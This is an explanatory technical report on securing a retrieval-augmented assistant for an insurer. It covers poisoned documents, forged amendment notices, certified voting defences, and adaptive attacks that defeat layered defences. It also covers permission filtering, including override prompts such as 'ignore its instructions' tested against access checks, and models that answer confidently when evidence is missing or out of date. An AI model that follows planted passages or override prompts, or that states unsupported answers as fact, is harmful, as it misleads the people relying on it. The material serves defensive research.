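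The filter that Yingyan He tested works almost like such a rule, because passages from files outside the manifest rank too low to reach the prompt. On 72 poisoned questions, it cut attack success from 15.7% to 2.3% and raised the share of correct answers from 42% to 86%. On 78 questions the attacker had not targeted, accuracy rose slightly, from 90% to 92%. But the filter's settings matter, since a variant that compared search results differently lost 32 points of accuracy on a clean corpus.

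The filter achieved this without refusing any questions. The same experiment included a control that checks each sentence of an answer against its cited source. Used alone, this control lowered attack success to 4.6% by refusing 72% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on the untargeted ones fell from 90% to 15%. Because a refusal counts as a failed attack, a system that answers very few questions can have a low attack success rate.

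Labelling passages as doubtful is less effective than removing them. Yingyan He cites an earlier study of a different attack, in which credibility labels cut attack success from 89.2% to 45.7%. The model still received the labelled passages and often relied on them.

A manifest-based filter blocks passages from any unregistered document, genuine or forged, because it does not judge content. If nobody registers the 2027 policy manual in time, the claims assistant will keep quoting the 2026 edition.

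### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, has the model answer the question from each passage separately, so that a false passage cannot affect how the model reads the others. The system then combines the answers. RobustRAG itself combines keywords or word-by-word predictions, but a simple vote illustrates the principle.

Let the leading answer have $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$. A planted passage that enters the top-k pushes an honest one out, so it can take one vote from the leader and give one to the runner-up. That shrinks the lead by two. If an attacker can replace $c$ passages, the lead shrinks by at most $2c$, and the winner is safe as long as

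$$v_1-v_2>2c$$

Suppose the search returns nine passages about the excess on a 2026 water claim. Seven give €500 and two give €250, so €500 wins the vote. If an attacker replaces two of the seven, €500 still wins by 5 to 4, but if the attacker replaces three, €250 wins by 5 to 4. The original result is therefore guaranteed against two corrupted passages but not three. This guarantee, called a robustness certificate, holds whatever the corrupted passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

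The insurer can also apply the rule when it does not know whether an attack has already happened. If the 7 to 2 vote includes two planted passages, putting the originals back could change the lead of five by at most four, so €500 would have won without the attack too.

A certified answer can still be wrong. If seven of the nine passages come from the 2023 manual, €250 wins with a valid certificate.

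The certificate also requires several passages to state the right answer. To tolerate $c$ corrupted passages, that answer needs a lead of at least $2c+1$, so at least that many passages must state it, three for one corruption and five for two. A policy manual may well state the excess only once, which gives a lead of at most one and no protection.

The passages have to come from independent sources, because anyone who altered a page indexed five times would control all five votes. If one source supplies several passages, the insurer should count corrupted sources instead of corrupted passages. Permission filters can reduce the number of votes further.

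Isolation also works poorly when the answer is spread over several passages. If one passage says that the policy covers water damage and another contains the exception for old pipes, no single vote reflects both.

Choudhary and colleagues tested RobustRAG on questions about recent news. Without any attack, the keyword version lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model, from 72% to 56%, and that of GPT-4o from about 70% to 64%. When one of ten passages was planted, the keyword version cut attack success on GPT-4o from 26.6% to 4.0% and raised accuracy from 55.6% to 62.6%. RobustRAG also needs one model call per passage.

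As the formula predicts, the protection fades as planted passages approach half of the total. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested RobustRAG on Natural Questions with Llama-2-13B and ten retrieved passages. RobustRAG lowered attack success from 68% to 30% with three planted passages, but only from 80% to 76% with five.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, wanted a guarantee that needs less computation, so they combine the passages before the model reads anything. Their method forms every possible group of $n$ passages from the $K$ retrieved ones and joins the embeddings in each group into one long vector. It then looks for the smallest ball that contains more than half of these vectors, takes the group at its centre and averages that group's embeddings, giving more weight to passages that resemble the question. This relies on groups without any planted passage being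 in the majority. With $\varepsilon$ planted passages, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

Ten passages form 45 pairs. Two corrupted passages leave 28 clean pairs, more than half, while three leave only 21. So with pairs, this method also tolerates two corrupted passages out of ten.

Voting, however, guarantees that the answer stays the same, while Tan and colleagues prove that planted passages can turn the combined embedding by at most a certain angle. That angle is twice the radius of the ball, or three times in the approximate version they compute. This guarantee is weaker, as the altered tax deduction shows. Changing one number barely moves an embedding, so the embeddings for €250 and €500 could both lie well within the limit.

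Tan and colleagues first write that they do not assume a strict separation between clean and planted passages in the embedding space, but later use a separability assumption to show that the centre belongs to the clean passages. Their main result is good. With 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, the attack success rate was 1% and accuracy was 71% on MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions. But RobustRAG's older guarantee is more useful for a handler who asks about an amount of money.

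### Why three layers failed together

No single defence is enough, and stacking several helps less when they miss the same attacks. If each of three layers misses 20% of attacks, only $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, get past all three if the layers fail independently, but 20% do if they all miss the same ones.

TriShieldRAG has a defence at each stage. It screens documents at intake, ranks the retrieved passages by the trust score above, and gives the remaining ones to three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2), which vote on the answer. If no two models agree, the system drops the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and accepts the result of the second vote.

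Mohanty and colleagues tested this on 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. They planted five passages per question. The fixed attacker used the standard PoisonedRAG attack, while the adaptive attacker knew how the intake screen worked. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Questions | Attacker | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
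|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Fixed | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adaptive | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Fixed | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adaptive | 86% | 85% |

On Natural Questions, the intake screen accounted for almost all of the drop in attack success from 79% to 1%. Against the adaptive attacker, it blocked none of the 500 planted documents, although this attacker was weak by research standards, with no access to the search model and no optimisation. The adaptive attack was also less effective against an undefended system, where it succeeded 56% of the time, so that is the right baseline for the 62% success rate against TriShieldRAG. The defence therefore raised the adaptive attack's success rate by six points on Natural Questions, and it made no measurable difference on HotpotQA.

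The trust score and the panel were supposed to catch what the screen missed, but both depend on the same retrieved passages. Planted passages that support one false claim share many words, which raises their consistency score. On Natural Questions, they began to score higher than genuine passages once they made up about 21% of the retrieved set, whereas Mohanty and colleagues had expected this only at 50%. The threshold was 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO, and the researchers have not found a way to predict it for a new corpus.

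When the three models disagreed, the system dropped the least trusted passages, which by then included the legitimate ones. The models voted again on the remaining passages and chose the attacker's answer more often than they would have without the defence.

In a further test on Natural Questions, Mohanty and colleagues bypassed the intake screen and set the number of planted passages themselves:

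| Planted passages out of five | Attack success | Average agreement in the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when every passage was false. They come from three companies, but they all read the same text, so their answers are not independent. RobustRAG bases each answer on a different passage, so one forged passage corrupts only one vote.

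These results, if anything, overstate how well TriShieldRAG works. The researchers had labelled the planted documents as planted, which gave them a source rating of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary documents. An insurer that could label forged invoices this reliably could exclude them without the rest of the system.

### Defences with better results

GuardRAG looks for groups of planted passages. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates, clusters the rest by their embeddings and deletes the most suspicious cluster of three or more passages. A cluster is suspicious if it is large, tightly packed and very relevant to the question.

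Jiao and colleagues tested it against three attacks, each using five planted passages: PoisonedRAG without access to the search model, PoisonedRAG optimised against the search model, and the newer PoisonCraft. The average attack success rate across six language models ranged from 0.8% to 16.2%, depending on the attack and question set.

None of these attacks was designed with GuardRAG in mind, so Jiao and colleagues added two that were. The milder one succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 76% against an undefended system. The stronger one, which used feedback from the defence, succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77%, and only 64% of the answers were correct. TriShieldRAG's result was far worse, but the attackers and models were different, so the figures don't show which system is better. For both systems, the team that built the defence also built the attack, and an outsider might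 try harder.

The insurer has a more specific reason to hesitate, because its documents contain a lot of legitimate repetition. Unlike voting, which counts agreement between passages as support, GuardRAG treats close agreement as a warning sign. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, without any attack, accuracy fell from 90% to 72% because the filter deleted correct text. The excess clauses in the insurer's 2023 and 2026 manuals might differ by a single number, in which case GuardRAG would probably treat them as duplicates and keep whichever ranked higher. Jiao and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is unreliable when the search retrieves only a few planted passages, and the repair shop uploaded just one invoice.

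*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence better suited to a single false passage. It first trains the search model to rank false passages lower. For each question, the language model then answers once with all five passages and once with each passage left out, and the system removes the passage whose absence most changes the answer or the model's certainty. This takes six model calls, plus one more if the system writes a new answer.

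Attack success fell to zero in every test of the second layer. However, it was at most about 10% without that layer, each question had no more than one planted passage, and there was no adaptive attacker. Each test had between 33 and 190 questions that an attack could affect. Even in the largest test, zero successes is compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%, by the same arithmetic as in the drug-manufacturing example.

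Kumar and colleagues report that RAGuard misses coordinated documents, because the others still support the same false answer when one is removed. It can also remove an honest passage that contains information no other passage has. If only one page of the manual states the excess, leaving out that page is likely to change the answer more than leaving out any other.

Choudhary and colleagues built a filter that measures how much attention the model gives each passage while writing and removes passages that receive far more than the others. Adaptive attacks on the filter succeeded up to 35% of the time, but they required full access to the model and up to about three hours of computation per question. The filter is designed for cases where planted passages are in the minority and at least two genuine passages support the right answer. Questions about policy terms often don't meet the second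 condition, so the insurer has good reason to rely on approved sources first and use these filters as a supplement.

### When a wrong answer breaks the rules

Building regulations are another field in which one official document determines the answer. In the November 2026 thesis, Yingyan He attacked an assistant that answers questions using the UK's Approved Documents, the government's guidance on meeting the building regulations. The assistant runs on LightRAG, an open-source system that searches both passages and an automatically built network of facts.

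The thesis used 150 questions, 93 of them about provisions that protect lives. With five planted passages per question and no defence, the assistant gave the attacker's value instead of the true one for 33 of the 150. The provenance filter's results above come from a different attack, so they do not show how many of these 33 errors it would have prevented. Readers would have had little chance of noticing such errors. In a comparison of clean and poisoned versions of the corpus, poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but the share of strongly worded answers by only 4.3 points.

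In a smaller test, Yingyan He invented amendment notices dated 2026 for three provisions and asked about each provision six times. All 18 answers repeated the invented value and presented it as the replacement for the original rule. One notice lowered the required height of guarding at a roof edge from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm. The automatic scoring marked many of the answers as correct because they also contained the true value, described as the old rule.

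This robustness failure becomes a compliance failure when a designer specifies the 1,000 mm guarding. The building then falls short of the official guidance, even if the designer relied in good faith on an answer with citations. It is in breach unless the firm can show that it meets the regulations in some other way.

The claims assistant has the same weakness. A forged amendment to the 2026 policy manual could lead it to write that the excess used to be €500 and no longer applies. That answer would pass the insurer's accuracy test if the test only looked for "€500". The thesis recommends that answers state the document, edition and start date they rely on, and that someone check any announced amendment against the official source before acting on it. At the insurer, that source would be the manifest of approved manuals. An answer to a test question about the excess should count as correct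 only if it gives both the right amount and the right edition.

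## Enforcing user permissions during retrieval

An approved and accurate document can still do harm if the assistant shows it to the wrong person. On the insurer's file server, every claim file has a list of the people and groups who may open it. If the personnel officer clicks on a colleague's file, the server checks the list and denies access. The assistant needs an equivalent check, which it does not get automatically.

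### How files lose their permissions

The intake software has to read every file, so the insurer gives it an account that can open all of them. Each file's access list stays on the server unless a developer copies it to the passages. If nobody copies it, the index stores a medical report as a dozen passages that any user's search can return, even though access to the original file is still restricted.

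The search does not make up for this, because relevance scores ignore permissions. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the set of passages that a user $u$ with question $q$ should be able to get as

$$\{d\in D:\ \text{relevance}(q,d)>\theta\ \wedge\ P(u,d)=\text{permit}\}$$

where $\theta$ is a relevance threshold and $P$ is the access policy. Ordinary retrieval tests only the first condition. The researchers put 300 documents from three invented departments into one system and had users ask for another department's documents 300 times. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of these requests returned at least one forbidden passage. With the check, none did.

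The fix therefore starts at intake, when the software should copy each file's owner and access rules to every passage made from it. An insurer that builds on open-source software may have to add this itself. *AI Engineering Blueprint for On-Premises Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* lists access control among the parts that existing open-source RAG applications lack.

### Roles, attributes and separate customers

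Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs. Anyone with the "claims handler" role may read claim files, and anyone with the "personnel officer" role may read the staff cover. This is simple to manage but coarse. It would let a handler read colleagues' claims that someone else is handling, and the insurer would need a new role for every contractor's job.

Attribute-based access control compares properties of the user, the document and the situation. The rule for the contractor could permit a passage if its claim number is on the contractor's assignment list and the job is still open. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) combines a role condition with a relationship condition. At the insurer, the user could have to be both a claims handler and assigned to the claim.

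In that system, a fixed rule determines access before the language model receives any documents. The rule ignores the wording of the request, so a user cannot gain access by rephrasing it. Arceo and Narsing tried 90 prompts that impersonated other roles, claimed to be for debugging or told the model to ignore its instructions. None retrieved another department's data when the permission check was in place, compared with 62% to 80% without it. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) also argues for keeping the decision outside the model, though it describes AI as useful for helping people write and review the rules.

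The check has to run on the insurer's own server. If it runs in the contractor's copy of the software, a modified copy can skip it.

Stricter separation is necessary when several companies share a system. Suppose the insurer sells its assistant to two smaller insurers. It could run a complete copy of the system for each customer, which is expensive, or put all three companies' passages in one table with a column identifying each passage's owner. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a retrieval engine built on the PostgreSQL database. The engine supports a shared table, but the paper recommends giving each customer a schema, which is a separate set of tables within the same database. Staff can then delete a departing customer's data by dropping the schema.

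For shared tables, many databases offer row-level security. Each passage is a row, and the database adds the permission condition to every query. If a developer writes a query for the ten nearest passages and leaves out the permission condition, the database still returns only rows that the user may read. PostgreSQL does not apply these policies to administrators or, by default, to the table's owner, so the assistant must connect through an ordinary account. It must also pass the user's identity to the database.

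*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared filtering inside PostgreSQL with filtering in application code. Across 1,000 queries, filtering in application code leaked another customer's data twice (0.2%), while filtering in the database leaked none. The leaks came from simulated bugs, so the 0.2% rate is not an estimate of how often real systems fail.

A rule that the database enforces in one place is easier to get right than one that developers must repeat in every query. This argument is stronger than the number the paper reports. But the paper's sample query has the customer condition written in by hand, and a developer could leave that line out of the next query, a risk that only a true row-level policy removes.

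### Filtering after the search or before it

Suppose the contractor asks about water damage behind a roof. The system can apply the permissions after the search (post-filtering) or before it (pre-filtering):

| Step | Post-filtering | Pre-filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the whole index | Work out which passages the contractor may read |
| 2 | Keep the ten best passages | Search only those passages |
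| 3 | Check the contractor's permission for each of the ten | Keep the ten best passages |
| 4 | Drop the forbidden ones and send the rest to the model | Send all ten to the model |

Post-filtering is easy to add to an existing system. *RAG Authorization*, a guide to the authorisation tool OpenFGA, describes document-level checks that work with any vector database. If the filter works and runs before prompt assembly, no forbidden text reaches the model, but very little permitted text may remain.

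If the contractor may read a share $p$ of the corpus, and permission is independent of relevance, a top-k search followed by filtering leaves $kp$ passages on average. The chance that it leaves none is

$$(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.1$ and $k=10$, one passage remains on average, and none remains in $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of cases. In those cases, the contractor is told that there is no information, although the corpus may contain plenty that the contractor is allowed to read. If the contractor is allowed to read only 1% of the corpus, no passage remains in about 90% of cases.

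The usual remedy is to retrieve more passages than the model needs. If the contractor may read 10% of the corpus, the system must fetch 29 passages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one permitted passage, or 299 if the contractor may read only 1%.

In practice, permissions and relevance are related, so assuming they are independent can cause errors in either direction. If the contractor asks about an assigned claim by number, keyword search will probably rank permitted passages first. But if the contractor asks about roof damage in general, the best matches may come from thousands of similar storm claims assigned to other people.

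Arceo and Narsing measured the loss in recall using a database that could filter only after the search and that fetched five times as many passages as needed. Recall here is the share of relevant, permitted passages that made it into the final five.

| Passages in the corpus | Recall with post-filtering |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Recall fell in exact proportion to the size of the corpus, probably more because the test data was artificial than because real documents behave this way. An insurer should expect to lose some recall, though not necessarily this much. Recall stayed at 1.0 with databases that apply the filter during the search.

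Post-filtering did much better in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which tested permissions on the stored memories of AI assistants. It recovered exactly as much permitted evidence as checking permission before ranking, because the system fetched 20 items and each case contained only eight distractors, so forbidden items could never fill the list. Post-filtering is therefore adequate when the system fetches more passages than there are forbidden ones ranked above the permitted ones, but the insurer cannot count on that after a large storm.

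The same experiment included a search with no permission check, which put forbidden items into 82% of the texts prepared for the model. This search also found less of the evidence users were allowed to see, because forbidden items took up places in the top five results. Recall among the top five was 0.298 higher with the check.

### What pre-filtering costs

In Arceo and Narsing's tests, the permission check added about 19 milliseconds, most of it spent getting the user's identity from another server, while the hosted model took three to seven seconds to write an answer.

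Restricting a search to permitted passages can lower recall or make the search slower. HNSW, a common type of vector index, links each passage to others with similar embeddings, and the search follows these links towards the passages closest to the question. If 90% of passages are forbidden and the search may visit only permitted ones, most links are unusable, and it can miss relevant passages because it gets stuck before reaching them. If the search may pass through forbidden passages without returning them, it takes longer because it has to visit about 100 passages to collect ten permitted ones.

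For a user with few permissions, the system can skip the index and compare the question with every permitted passage. If the contractor may read 2,000 passages out of a million, this takes very little time and misses nothing. The insurer could also build a separate index for each role, which makes searches fast but duplicates shared documents and works poorly when permissions change with every job.

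Budigi and Sirigiri found that filters made searches faster. On 50,000 documents, the median search in their combined database took 0.91 milliseconds without filters and 0.46 with filters on customer and category. But they did not measure recall, which filtering may have lowered in their setup. They used version 0.6 of pgvector, the PostgreSQL extension for vector search. When that version searches an HNSW index, it collects the nearest candidates, 40 by default, before applying the filters. If the user may read 10% of the rows, four candidates remain on average.

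This is as safe as pre-filtering because forbidden rows never leave the database, but it can lose permitted passages in the same way as post-filtering. Later versions can keep searching until they have enough rows. Code that looks like a pre-filter therefore doesn't guarantee good recall, so the insurer should measure recall for its most restricted users as well as for handlers.

### What counts as exposed

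Namboothiri calls the stricter order authorization-first retrieval, in which the system must settle permissions before it decides which passages are candidates. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that in Namboothiri's 2026 experiments, the retrieve-then-filter pattern exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries.

"Exposed" here means that the search retrieved passages the user was not allowed to read, not that the user saw them. Post-filtering looks bad by this measure even when the filter works perfectly, because it fetches forbidden passages before dropping them. Under the same assumption of independence, even a user who is allowed to read 90% of the corpus would have at least one forbidden passage in the top ten for about 65% of questions.

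Leaks into answers were rarer: the survey reports two rates, 41.3% and 29.5%, both based on keyword matching. Checking permissions first reduced both rates and the 86.1% figure to zero. The answer rates are more worrying than the 86.1%, since a model can leak a forbidden passage only if the filter missed it or ran too late.

Retrieving restricted passages can do damage even if the user never sees them. If the insurer sends the top passages to an outside company's model for re-ranking before filtering them, that company receives medical reports that are withheld from the contractor. The passages may also end up in logs.

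Shared indexes can also leak information without returning any forbidden text. Keyword search often calculates how rare a word is across the whole corpus. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) cites earlier work that used these statistics to find out whether a chosen word occurred in private documents. Its own attack uses small differences in how long PostgreSQL's row-level security takes to respond, and learns far more than whether a word is present. Arceo and Narsing exclude such side channels from their guarantee. These side channels are harder to exploit through an assistant that takes seconds to answer and shows no scores, but two competing insurers would still have good reason to want separate indexes.

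### Guessed and mistaken permissions

These controls depend on every passage having the right permission label. Passages in old archives often have no label, so it is tempting to let a model infer from the text who should be allowed to read them.

*ARBITER* (2025) describes an AI-driven filter for role permissions. According to the survey *Protection Is Not One Event*, the filter was right on 85% of 389 queries. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.89, while a simple static filter reached 0.93 to 0.94. The survey also describes a filter by Byun and colleagues that stops confidential questions from going to outside models. It caught 99% of them under normal conditions but only 74% when users did not name the project concerned, as people who work on one project all day are quite likely to do.

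A learned filter may help find files that need labels or flag labels that look wrong, but it is a poor substitute for a rule when a mistake would disclose a diagnosis.

Labels that people assign can be wrong too. The survey includes a test of this on 192 documents with four language models. The ranges cover all four models.

| Labels | Forbidden documents let through | Quality of ordinary answers (F1) |
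|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 0.250–0.369 |
| Some missing, and the system then allows access | 12.5% | 0.252–0.369 |
| Some missing, and the system then denies access | 0% | 0.226–0.349 |
| Some wrong | 12.5% | 0.241–0.350 |

Denying access to unlabelled documents stopped the leaks and reduced answer quality only slightly, so it should be the default. It does not prevent leaks caused by wrong labels. If a clerk saves a medical report in a folder that all staff may read, the software will copy the wrong permission to every passage of the report.

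Errors can spread further in systems that also search a network of linked facts. If a repair shop appears both in a claim the contractor is allowed to read and in one the contractor isn't, the search can follow the shop's name from the first to the second, so the system has to check permissions again at every link. The survey reports that defences for such systems remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels are randomly corrupted.

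### Permissions that have changed

A correct label can also go out of date. Suppose the contractor's job ends at nine in the morning, but the index copies permissions from the file server only at midnight. The contractor can search the claims for another 15 hours. The copying schedule matters much more than the gap between updates to separate metadata and vector tables, which Budigi and Sirigiri measured at an average of 3.54 milliseconds in a test where one update immediately followed the other.

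*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines a similar fault in the memories of AI agents, where an ordinary search can return revoked records. One defence it tests excludes records marked as revoked, which works only if the store makes that mark available to the search.

The insurer can reduce the delay by labelling passages with a group, such as "storm job 14", rather than a list of names. When the contractor leaves, staff remove one person from the group instead of updating thousands of passages. The system should check group membership in the live directory each time someone asks a question.

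A retrieval system can also check permissions twice. The first check uses the labels in the index to narrow the search, and the second looks up the current permissions on the file server for the ten passages about to enter the prompt. The second check catches permissions withdrawn since the last index update, but it cannot find passages to which the user has just gained access. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a similar move from a single role check before retrieval to finer filters and a second check before the model receives the text.

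If the assistant keeps retrieved passages in the chat, the system should recheck the user's permission to see them at every turn, or drop them. Otherwise, the contractor can keep asking about those passages after the job has ended.

### When the reader is allowed but the use is not

Offices also put confidentiality labels on documents, and these can restrict what software does with a file as well as who may open it. In early 2026, Microsoft confirmed that a bug had let Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential from users' own Drafts and Sent Items folders, despite policies meant to keep them out of the assistant. Microsoft said the bug gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. If so, the access controls worked but the restriction on use failed. An insurer that relies on such labels has to test them separately from its permissions.

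People other than the user may also read the response. The position paper *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who uses a RAG tool to draft a reply to Bob. If the system checks only Alice's permissions, the draft may contain information Bob should not see. The paper argues that systems should enforce the permissions of everyone involved in the interaction.

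This rule would have helped with the planted invoice, because a search for a letter to the repair shop would have left out the claimant's medical report. Applied strictly, however, it would also exclude the policy manual, which the shop has no right to open but the handler may need to quote in the letter. The insurer would need a separate list of what it may tell each kind of recipient, and the assistant would need the recipient's identity before searching, but handlers often decide only later who they will forward an answer to.

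Access control also doesn't limit what people do with text they are allowed to read. The contractor may see every storm claim on the assignment list, and no permission rule prevents them from asking for the claims one by one and copying the answers into a private file.

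## Answering when the evidence is missing, contradictory or out of date

Even if nobody has planted a false document and every permission is correct, the search can return passages that don't settle the question. Language models often answer anyway. The claims handler can run into four situations of this kind:

| Situation | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the corpus answers the question | The handler asks about balcony solar panels, which no edition of the manual mentions | State that it found no rule, and refer the handler to the policy team |
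| The corpus has the answer, but the search returned irrelevant passages | A question about frozen pipes brings up passages on frozen food | Search again in other words; if that fails, state that it found no rule |
| Two editions conflict | The 2023 manual gives an excess of €250 and the 2026 manual gives €500 | Use the edition in force on the date of the damage and name it; if the date is missing, give both amounts and ask for it |
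| The only passage found is out of date | For a 2026 claim, the search returns only the 2023 clause | State that the clause does not apply to this claim, and give no amount |

The model cannot tell the first two situations apart, because in both it receives passages without the answer. The same problem arises when permissions remove most of the results. The model can therefore safely reply "I found no rule on solar panels", but not "solar panels are not covered".

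Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, call the second kind of reply a premise denial. They asked 27 models about features of the video game Minecraft that were newer than the documents in the corpus. When asked about copper horse armor, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item existed. The same mistake in a letter from the insurer could deny a customer cover they have.

The system can use dates to resolve a conflict between two editions, but not between the 2026 manual and a 2026 circular when both are in force. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes detecting conflicts in a separate step before the model writes anything, and leaving the decision to a person. This suits the insurer because someone in the policy team has to correct one of the documents anyway.

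### The EnterpriseRAG benchmark

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on these failures. The China Mobile researchers took 491 real questions from company logs in six fields, including medicine, law and finance, and turned them into 983 test items, which experts checked. In 447 items the retrieved passages contain a lot of irrelevant text, in 227 they lack the information needed, and in 309 they contradict each other.

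Each question comes with about eight instructions, such as "use a numbered list" or "if sources conflict, present both". The looser of the two main scores is the share of instructions that an answer follows, and the strict score is the share of answers that follow every instruction. The table gives both scores for the items with irrelevant text, and the share of contradictions that each model pointed out in the conflict items.

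| Model | Reasons before answering | Instructions followed | All followed | Conflicts pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Yes | 83.8% | 26.8% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 83.7% | 26.5% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 83.3% | 25.3% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 83.1% | 21.9% | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 82.2% | 22.1% | 29.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | Yes | 81.6% | 21.5% | 40.1% |
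| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | No | 80.6% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 80.0% | 19.5% | 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 79.8% | 19.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 77.2% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 77.0% | 14.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | No | 76.4% | 13.2% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 75.5% | 12.3% | 23.9% |

Miao and colleagues describe the 57-point gap between the best model's two scores as a collapse. Most of it is simple arithmetic. If a model follows each of 8.4 instructions (the average) with a probability of 0.838, and the failures are independent, it follows all of them with a probability of

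$$0.838^{8.4}\approx 0.23$$

The actual 26.8% is slightly better than that, so the scores are not evidence that models have special trouble combining instructions. The strict score still matters to the insurer, because a letter with the right layout is still bad if it uses the wrong edition. One remedy is to give the model fewer instructions. If ordinary software handled the layout and reference numbers, leaving the model with three instructions, the same calculation would give 59%. That is probably optimistic, because the remaining instructions would be the ones about handling evidence, which the models failed most often.

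On the 227 items with missing information, the right response was to say that the passages did not contain the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did this most often, in 42.7% of cases, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct did it in 6.6%. In one item, someone detained for five days for a minor theft asks whether an administrative review could reduce the penalty. The 20 retrieved documents include a rule about what courts may do but not the law on administrative reviews. Qwen3-235B-Instruct applied the court rule and cited it. The Thinking version of the model said it could not answer from the materials.

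Models that were good at refusing were not necessarily good at noticing conflicts. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out only 26.9% of conflicts, and nine other models pointed out more. However, the scoring is harsh because an answer earns credit only if it describes the contradiction, so an assistant that picked the right edition for a 2026 claim without mentioning the contradiction would score zero.

Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-235B's refusal score by 18.1 points. DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned first, scored 14.4 points higher at pointing out conflicts than DeepSeek-V3.1, which did not. Models also did better on items whose instructions stated how to handle the problem. This improvement was significant in all 13 models for conflicts, but in only two for missing information. Miao and colleagues suggest that this is because a contradiction is visible in the text, whereas noticing a gap requires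 judging whether the evidence is sufficient. They did not assign the instructions at random, so other differences between the items may explain part of the effect. Even so, the insurer should write a rule for conflicts into the prompt, but should not rely on a similar rule to handle missing information.

The researchers constructed about 95% of the gaps and 91% of the conflicts, and all the material is in Chinese. Models did about equally well on the constructed conflicts and the 27 natural ones. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) has a similar name, but it uses about 500,000 invented company documents and has only 20 questions on conflicts and 20 without an answer, so the two benchmarks' scores are not comparable.

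### Newer models

None of the 13 models is current. Later experiments used other questions, but they give little reason to think newer models have solved the problem.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested models on 557 questions with answers in Wikipedia, after deleting every passage that could answer them. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 declined to answer in less than 3% of cases. They answered correctly from memory in 28% to 42% of cases and incorrectly in 35% to 53%. A system prompt telling them to answer "unknown" without evidence raised refusals to only 17%. No model has memorised the insurer's private manual, so answers from memory would be less accurate there.

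Some newer models often decline to answer, but not necessarily when they should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised Astra's rate by only 11 percentage points. Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's release date and how often it correctly responded that it lacked the answer.

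### Telling the editions apart

Changing one number barely moves a passage's embedding, so the insurer cannot rely on the search to find the right edition.

A model tends to answer from whichever version of a document it is given, even an outdated one. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. They counted how often one genuine but outdated document made a model answer incorrectly when it had answered correctly without any document. This happened in 30% of cases for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. When the prompt also told the models to follow the documentation, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 stopped giving the correct answer to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had previously answered correctly.

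The instruction to follow the documents resembles the system prompt that the German data protection authorities recommend for stopping a model from using what it learned in training. The instruction still makes sense for the insurer, because the model has never seen its manual, but it makes the choice of documents more important.

Putting a date on each document does not reliably stop models from using outdated information. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same document and changed only the date for which they had to answer, so that the document was valid for one date and outdated for the other. With dates alone, the models rarely changed their answers. When the prompt stated when the old rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47. Smaller models improved less.

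Each passage of the 2023 manual should therefore include a line such as "applies to damage from 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2024". Better still, the search can look up the date of the damage in the claim file and return only passages whose dates cover it. If there are none, the assistant should decline to answer.

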